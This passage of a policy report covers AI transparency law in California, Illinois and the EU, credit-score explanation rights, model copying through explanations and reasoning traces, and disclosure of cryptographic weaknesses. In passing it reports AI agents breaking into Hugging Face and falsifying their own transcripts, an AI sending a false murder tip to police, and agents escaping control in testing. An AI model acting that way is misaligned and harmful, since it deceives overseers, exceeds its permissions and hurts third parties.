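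*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that Illinois went further with a law signed on 6 July 2026, becoming the only US jurisdiction to require developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, this requirement applies to large frontier developers, and the three laws are otherwise nearly identical. An auditor could catch the missing number in the virus example by comparing the summary with the test records, if the audit covers them.

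All three laws may be temporary. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, frontier or not, and requires different disclosures to three audiences.

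The European Commission's AI Office can ask for technical documentation on how the provider built and tested the model, including the compute used for training. Companies that build products on the model receive different documents, which cover its abilities, its limits, how to integrate it, and the type and provenance of its training data, but not the compute figure. The provider may protect its trade secrets when it informs these companies.

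The public gets the least information. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission has issued a template for it. For text collected from the web, a large provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. A newspaper may therefore find its website on the list, but a novelist can't use the summary to check whether a particular book was included. Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

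Open-source models are exempt from the first two sets of documents unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is separate from the code on marking AI content. Signatories use a standard form that shows who is entitled to each item, and keep the documentation for ten years. Signatories with systemic-risk models also give the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The public version can therefore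 contain less than in California, but the regulator gets much more.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Developers have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days, even if nobody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit that category more easily than California's definitions. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased model.

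EU legislators changed the Act's timetable in 2026, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
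| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The original dates for the last two rows were August 2026 and August 2027. The Act's logging duties will not apply to a lender's credit model until December 2027.

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. One ground for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

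### California's first year

The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. In August, a state official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face, the year's most prominent incident, "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

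The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these covers agents breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This comes closer to describing the agents' behaviour, since METR found that some had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first, since it decides whether to file a report.

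Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it invited in. Mission Local reports that these investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks it would have covered the attack.

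OpenAI now also wants a wider law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's proposal that the law include conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model sent the tip through an ordinary web form.

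The release reports have also led to a dispute. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that, at this rating, the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

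OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified it in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

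This case shows how the law is useful and where it is weak. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the promise and the report. But a developer that writes its own promise can benefit from making it vague. If a company can interpret an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the framework doesn't constrain it much.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had served an investigative subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

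Much of California's complaint against OpenAI is about disclosure. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, asked the company for comment but reported no reply.

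These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the state learned about dozens of failures only by investigating, months after it began requiring incident reports. SB 53's redaction rule wouldn't have helped, because it covers documents developers publish, not their answers to subpoenas.

### Paperwork or evidence?

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted some of these problems. It argued that nothing in the law stops a company from writing that "we do essentially nothing" about these risks, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It also expected that, without outside verification, the state would catch only fairly egregious cases. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear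 to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, defends SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). It argues that making rules too early may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose evidence and lets officials check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

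This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but so far California mostly trusts what developers report and does little to verify it. Officials receive summaries that the developers write, and learn of incidents that the developers judge serious enough to report. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California strengthen independent assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested. The Illinois audits would provide much of the missing verification if the auditors can see the underlying records.

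Other critics object that disclosure laws reveal too much. The clearest example is xAI's December 2025 lawsuit to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that forcing it to publish this information takes its property without compensation. The Institute for Law & AI points out, however, that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary has to be. A company might be able to comply without revealing anything valuable.

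The objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets and keeps the most sensitive reports confidential. The disputes over the Hugging Face attack and GPT-5.3-Codex were about missing information and unclear promises, so evidence from the first year favors the critics who think the law requires too little.

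## Can a person get an explanation without the company losing its secrets?

The laws on frontier models do little for someone who can't get a phone contract because of a credit score. In the EU, that person can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and a company can usually provide one without disclosing its model. But the less an explanation reveals about the model, the harder it is for the person to check whether it is true.

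### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a customer the courts call CK. An Austrian mobile phone company refused her a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from the information D&B had given her how it had arrived at the score.

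That ruling was final, but D&B gave her no further information. In January 2020 the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying that D&B had already told her enough. CK went to court again. In February 2022 the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), referred the case to the Court of Justice, which decided it in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won.

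The information D&B gave CK also seems to have been wrong. It showed that she had very good credit, but the phone company turned her down based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. Even a perfect explanation of the score she had seen would not have explained the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to hand over, and the expert produced a demanding list.

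| What D&B should provide | What CK could do with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data it used, such as date of birth, address and sex | Find wrong entries |
| The mathematical formula | Recalculate her score |
| The value it gave her for each factor | See what counted against her |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | See how close she was to a better value |
| Scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that D&B had really used this rule |

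With all this, CK could have checked D&B's account, though probably only with an expert's help. But the last item would have exposed information about other people, and the formula was the secret D&B wanted to protect.

### What the Court decided

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers had argued for years about whether this includes an explanation, because the GDPR mentions one only in its preamble. The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation. CK could demand one of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because without it she could not effectively contest the decision. The company had to provide it even if its system was complex.

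The Court held in paragraph 59 that a company can't comply by just sending the person a complex formula or just describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For credit scores, it suggested in paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. D&B also had to explain why the score it showed her differed from the one behind the refusal.

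CK might have learned a good deal from a counterfactual. If it had shown that she would have passed with a different address, she would have had a strong reason to object, even if moving house to get a phone contract was impractical. But the court didn't say which counterfactual a company must choose. D&B could choose the least embarrassing one, as the lender could in the earlier example.

The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a company's trade secrets. National law can't settle the matter in advance, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must therefore show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is actually secret, it is valuable because it is secret,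 and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and D&B can no longer decide for itself whether its formula qualifies.

The Court said that sending someone a complex formula doesn't count as explaining the decision, but it did not say that a company never has to reveal its formula. An authority that weighed the interests could still order a company to disclose part of the formula in addition to explaining the decision.

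### Later rulings and a second right

Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the body that represents credit agencies. It warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, because the explanation must address the individual's own case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to explain or cooperate.

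A German regional court, the LG Bayreuth (2025), went further that April. According to the published summary of its ruling, a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight, and can't refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. The person may also be able to claim damages if opaque processing leaves them feeling powerless. Other courts may not agree. If they do, agencies with simple scores will have few secrets left, because anyone who knows every weight in a sum more or less knows the formula.

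Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, and significantly affects the person. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, so CK might have been able to ask the phone company itself.

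In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR right because it applies even when a human made the final decision, as long as the system's output was likely to influence that decision substantially. They admit that a separate right became less necessary in 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

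Article 86 may require less detail, though. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, it requires an explanation of the AI's role and the content of the decision, but not of the logic that led to the decision.

It is also unclear when Article 86 will start to help people. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the amending law (available on EUR-Lex) left that date unchanged for Article 86. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them have been delayed until December 2027. The Act also won't apply to most high-risk systems introduced before then unless their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its present model may therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it may still owe one under the GDPR.

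The GDPR right could become weaker. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the changes, describes a European Commission proposal that would replace the general ban on automated decisions with a conditional permission and let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive or excessive. The limits on requests would directly affect explanations, since the right CK used is part of the right to access one's data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the proposal was still under negotiation in July.

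### Explaining instead of disclosing

The lender could explain the refusal by telling the applicant that she would have passed without her two missed payments, which would disclose almost nothing about its model. If it replaced its rule with a neural network and sent her every weight, it would disclose the whole model without explaining the refusal. Disclosure lets outsiders with the right skills look for whatever interests them. An explanation saves them that work, but the company chooses what goes into it.

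Some European legal scholars argue that explanation is replacing disclosure, and that this helps companies keep secrets. Transparency once meant that outsiders could examine the evidence. A company that explains its own model decides what outsiders learn, and they can't compare its account with the model itself. If the law requires only explanations, the company has less need to justify its secrecy. Journalists and researchers then lose the chance to find faults that ordinary customers would miss.

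Some lawyers' advice supports this argument. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) called it "concerning" that companies might have to show trade secrets to a court or authority, and suggested they prepare simple explanations to avoid having to disclose technical information such as algorithms. This is legal, but it reveals a weakness in the Court's solution. An authority usually sees the model only if the company claims a secret and somebody pursues the case. If the customer accepts a simple explanation, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever check it.

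SCHUFA took a similar approach in 2022, when it launched an online simulator that explained the main influences on its score using 1,800 combinations of answers. Its chief executive called the simulator a milestone for transparency, but Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, considered that an exaggeration because the formula remained secret.

The opposite view is that most people need reasons and have no use for code. CK wanted to know why she couldn't have a cheap phone contract, and she could not have learned that from a formula unless somebody helped her apply it. Many people don't look at the information they can already get. Fiedler (2026) reports that many Germans apparently never used their right to a free copy of their credit data, which SCHUFA sent by post. Verivox, the comparison site that supplied the figures, sells loans and so has an interest in the subject, but the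 finding is plausible.

SCHUFA has since published its rule. The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* The new one, introduced in March 2026, gives points for twelve, which SCHUFA says don't include age, sex, origin or name (Biallo, 2026). People can also calculate their own score, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The rule is short enough that the formula itself can serve as much of the explanation. SCHUFA also says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, which should prevent the kind of mismatch that CK met.

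Publishing the rule did not satisfy everyone. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose rating fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances hadn't changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Complaints can't show how common this is, but they do show that people may have the whole rule and still lack the reason they want. They can see from the new table how they score now, but not why the old, secret formula rated them higher.

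The critics are therefore right that an explanation is a poor substitute for disclosure when somebody needs to check the company. They are less convincing if they mean that people like CK would be better off with the model than with a good explanation. Part of their case concerned a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no way to complain. The final Act lets people complain to the authorities, although Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this is much of a remedy.

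### How much an explanation gives away

Explanations can themselves reveal a company's secrets. Suppose a score is a simple sum of d factors:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x₁ to x_d are the applicant's data, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. A gradient explanation states how much the score changes when each factor rises by one unit. For this model, those numbers are the weights, so one explanation reveals all d of them. An outsider who sees only scores needs d + 1 well-chosen queries, one for each weight and one for b.

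The lender's rule has three factors, so a rival can work out the whole rule from four scores. An application with zero for everything scores 0, so b is 0. With the other factors at zero, one year at an address gives a score of 5, one missed payment gives −15, and 1,000 euros of income gives 20.

Shapley values reveal just as much if the company also states the averages it used. The refused applicant lost 20 points because she had lived at her address for 1 year instead of the average 5. Dividing −20 points by the difference of −4 years gives the weight of 5. In the same way, −24 / 1.6 gives −15 for missed payments, and −2 / −100 gives 0.02 for income.

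An ordinary refusal letter reveals less. Suppose it says that she would have passed with 850 euros more a month or with two fewer missed payments, and that one fewer would not have been enough. If she assumes the score is a simple sum, she can work out that each missed payment offsets between 425 and 850 euros of monthly income, but not that the true figure is 750.

Neural networks are harder to copy, because the gradient changes from one application to the next. But in 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues found in experiments that copying a model from gradients took far fewer queries than copying it from predictions alone. They also proved that, for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, the number of gradients needed depends on the number of neurons but not on the number of inputs. Other researchers have since copied models using counterfactuals, which help because they show where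 a refusal turns into an approval.

These attacks generally assume that the copier can send the model many applications and receive exact answers, but CK could ask about only one person. The risk is greater for an online tool that answers anyone, and a company can reduce it by limiting the number of queries or rounding the results. But rounding makes an explanation harder to check, and a company could use the risk of copying as an excuse for being vague.

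A copied rule may not help a competitor much, either. SCHUFA collects data from more than 10,000 companies, according to IamExpat. A competitor can read its published points table but can't score anyone without similar data. An agency whose advantage is an unusually good model would lose more by disclosing it.

Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. A model often behaves slightly differently on cases it was trained on, and its gradients can reflect the difference. An attacker may then guess whether a particular person was in the data. If the lender had trained a model only on people who went bankrupt, a correct guess would reveal a bankruptcy. Reza Shokri and colleagues found this kind of leak in some gradient-based explanations, while methods that test altered copies of the input seemed to leak less. Explanations that show the most influential past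 cases are riskier because they reveal real people's records. Later studies found that counterfactuals can also help attackers guess who was in the training data.

This kind of leakage is a good reason to avoid certain methods, but it hardly justifies refusing all explanations, because a sentence about the applicant's own missed payments reveals very little about anyone else. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have posed a more obvious privacy problem, so the referring court asked whether D&B could disguise the names or show the data only to a court.

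### Will people game a rule they know?

Public authorities often keep algorithms secret because they fear that people will game them. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a university that uses software to detect cheating in exams. A student who knew how the software worked might find a way to cheat unnoticed.

The effect of explaining a credit score depends on whether people respond by faking their data or by becoming better borrowers. An applicant who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by 15 points may set up automatic payments and stop missing bills. This raises both her score and her chance of repaying a loan, which is what the lender wants. Keeping her parents' address on file after moving out would also raise her score, but it wouldn't make her more likely to repay.

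Faking also hurts honest applicants. Suppose that 4 of 100 long-term residents fail to repay, compared with 10 of 100 recent movers. If half of the recent movers falsely claim to be long-term residents, the lender sees 150 apparent long-term residents, of whom 4 + 5 = 9 fail to repay, or 6% instead of 4%. When the lender updates its rule, it will give fewer points for living at one address for a long time, even to applicants who told the truth.

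The lender can prevent much of this gaming by checking the data. A payment history is hard to fake because it comes from banks and phone companies, but applicants can easily fake an address that nobody verifies. Some factors, such as date of birth, can't change, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent gaming and may hide discrimination.

Checking won't stop people from making real changes that have nothing to do with repaying a loan, such as putting off moving house to earn the points. Cynthia Rudin argues that in a well-designed system, people who try to improve their score also do what the system is meant to encourage. If they can raise it without becoming better borrowers, the lender has probably chosen a poor factor. A benefits office that treats low water use as a sign of fraud has the same problem, because a claimant who knows the rule can leave a tap running.

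Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud detection than for a credit score based on verified payment records, because the people a fraud system targets have every reason to evade it and may have no honest way to improve their result. SCHUFA's new score should provide some evidence, since if many people learn to fake a good rating, a larger share of those with good ratings will fail to repay. SCHUFA could publish that share every year.

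## When does openness harm security or privacy?

If openness about a credit score helps people game it, the lender makes some bad loans. Other kinds of openness can do more damage. Publishing a chatbot's logs can expose its users' private conversations, reasoning traces help rivals copy a model, and a published attack on encryption may help thieves. Publishing a test's questions can make the test useless. People have partly solved all of these problems, mostly by showing the material to fewer people or showing it later.

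### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They say ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they need its logs to prove it. They also suspected that some of the best evidence was in chats users had deleted. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, Judge Ona Wang suggested in January 2025 that users who heard about the case might delete conversations to hide what they had done. She refused to order preservation then, but on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data".

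The order overrode choices that users had made. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it covered temporary chats and the outputs OpenAI sent to business customers' software, which the company had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), that the evidence did not justify such a sweeping order. Gülen (2025) reports in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* that the company also claimed the order conflicted with the GDPR.

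That claim is plausible but uncertain. The GDPR tells companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and lets people ask for deletion. It makes exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or member state law. A US court order is neither EU nor member state law, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims, and it is hard to argue that a lawsuit about news articles makes it necessary to keep everybody's deleted chats.

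The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs causes less trouble, because data protection law overrides it and it applies to particular systems. A lender can refuse to delete a log that the law still requires it to keep, then delete the log when it has no further need for it. The GDPR also lets a refused applicant demand that the lender keep her data past the usual deletion date if she needs it for a legal claim. This is better than keeping everything, though the right to demand retention only helps people who realise in time that they have a claim.

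From late September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats under the court's order, but it still had to keep the chats it had already set aside. By then OpenAI and the Times were arguing about a sample of chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that the Times first sought 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later resisted handing over all 20 million, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case.

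If OpenAI was right, the sample still contained about 2,000 relevant chats. The company wanted to search for those and hand over only the results. But the publishers also needed the irrelevant chats to work out what share of chats reproduce an article. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. According to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, she found that the sample could help in assessing damages and OpenAI's fair use defence, and that it was small next to the "tens of billions" of logs the company stores. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

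Under the compromise, OpenAI has to remove identifying information from the logs, which are subject to strict confidentiality rules, including an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample also leaves out business and education customers.

Limiting who may read the logs probably protects users more than removing their names does. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at The New York Times, now a plaintiff in this case, soon traced one set of searches to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. People tell a chatbot far more about themselves than they type into a search box, so some of the users behind the 20 million chats must be identifiable even without their names. Those users are in much less danger when a few lawyers under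 a court order read the chats than they would be if the chats were published online.

### Why companies hide raw reasoning traces

A user might want to read a model's reasoning trace to check an answer, and a researcher might want to search it for signs of misbehaviour. But according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), OpenAI treats the raw trace as something to monitor rather than show to users, and Google's Gemini displays summaries.

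Companies mainly fear distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. A rival sends a model thousands of questions and trains a cheaper model on the responses. Traces are especially useful for this. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace can show which methods the model tried, where it went wrong and how it detected the error. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training on traces works substantially better than training on final answers alone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported attempts to copy their models.

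The public also has some interest in preventing the copying of models, because copies often lose the original's safety training, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) adds that traces can contain user data, secrets from the model's instructions and clues to how its refusals work. The concern about user data is weak if only the user who supplied the data sees the trace. The concern about secret instructions is stronger if, for example, a shop has given its chatbot confidential instructions about discounts and the trace would show them to customers.

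OpenAI gave another reason for hiding reasoning traces from users when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. It didn't want to train the model on how its traces should sound, so that they would stay useful for monitoring, and it didn't want to show users traces that the model hadn't been trained to make acceptable. OpenAI's later experiment with penalising traces supports the claim that leaving them untrained keeps them useful for monitoring.

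Hiding the traces makes copying harder but doesn't fully prevent it. Zhang found that another model could reconstruct detailed reasoning from the questions, answers and summaries that a company does show, and that training on these reconstructions substantially improved a rival's model. Meanwhile, honest users completely lose the information in the hidden traces.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents a small model that rewords reasoning traces so that people can still follow them but other models learn less from them. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 on a US maths competition after training on the original traces and 46.88 after training on the reworded ones, a drop that a rival might well accept.

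*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a riskier approach, which tampers with the sentences that matter most to the model's reasoning, and reports that the traces stay coherent. But these are also the sentences a user most needs when checking an answer, and a tampered trace that still reads well is worse evidence than an honest summary.

Even an honest summary can leave out what matters. If the lender's model miscalculated the applicant's debts in one line of a long trace, the summary might contain only the phrase "considered her finances". Summaries limit researchers too, so they often study open models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, and have to guess whether their findings apply to commercial models. The best compromise so far is to give raw traces to a few outside assessors, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who has agreed not to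 train a model on the traces is unlikely to use them to copy the original.

### Three ways to disclose a break in encryption

Cryptographers normally publish attacks on encryption, because people trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. In 2026, AI models began to find such attacks, and the models' developers disclosed the attacks in three different ways.

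| Disclosed | What was affected | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July | A proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher | The attacks themselves |
| 30 November | New standards, but only in theory | The full mathematics, after outside experts had two weeks with it |
| 2–5 December | Encryption in use today | That weaknesses exist |

The July case was easy because, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains, neither attack affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other worked on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Publication also let others check the results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys.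 A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and even then an expert has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

The November results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, concluded that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the new US standards.

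Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use. It still carried some risk, because CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. But the engineers who choose encryption for the next few decades also need to know about the attack, and CIRG could advise them to pick the highest security level their systems can support.

The December weaknesses are different because they affect encryption that people rely on now. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed finding such weaknesses, and urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. The NSA didn't name the affected systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately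 found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

### Telling the owner first

Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the owner, allowed time for a fix and then published. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if the owner meets the deadline. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, without giving details of the flaw. Without a deadline, an owner could keep a flaw secret forever and would have little reason to fix it.

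The AI companies also reported privately first, but the public has not been told what is broken or given a deadline. Some of this secrecy is justified. A software company can fix a flaw by sending out an update, but nobody owns a piece of mathematics, so every bank, hospital and phone maker has to replace it separately. Most organisations would miss a 90-day deadline. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the weaknesses longer than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

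The NSA is also an unusual recipient for the report because it both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that others haven't repaired. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many cryptographers distrust the agency, but that it has been the most useful source of technical information. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published only one statement, and it named no algorithms. Soghoian believes that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy.

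The secrecy has only partly worked, because attackers now have a fair idea where to look. Within hours of the NSA's advisory, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from its wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used type of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda suggested that RSA, an older method, might be acceptable for a while. But according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. A hospital's engineer therefore has conflicting advice about what to replace first.

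Waiting also carries a security risk. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually read. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter since the summer.

### Should the research slow down?

VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did so.

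Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American companies stopped looking, others would still find the weaknesses, and defenders would learn of them later.

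The December findings support this argument, because two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and a third could presumably do the same. But theft is still a concern, since nobody can steal an attack that a company hasn't developed. Slowing down might therefore make sense for a company with poor security, even if it would be a mistake for the field as a whole. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers.

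### Giving defenders a head start

Developers face a similar choice when a model is good at hacking. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model widely but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, OpenAI restricted another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports.

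A model that finds security flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, so it matters who gets to use it first. In August, more than 100 companies wrote in an open letter that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Defenders have only until attackers get a model that is about as good.

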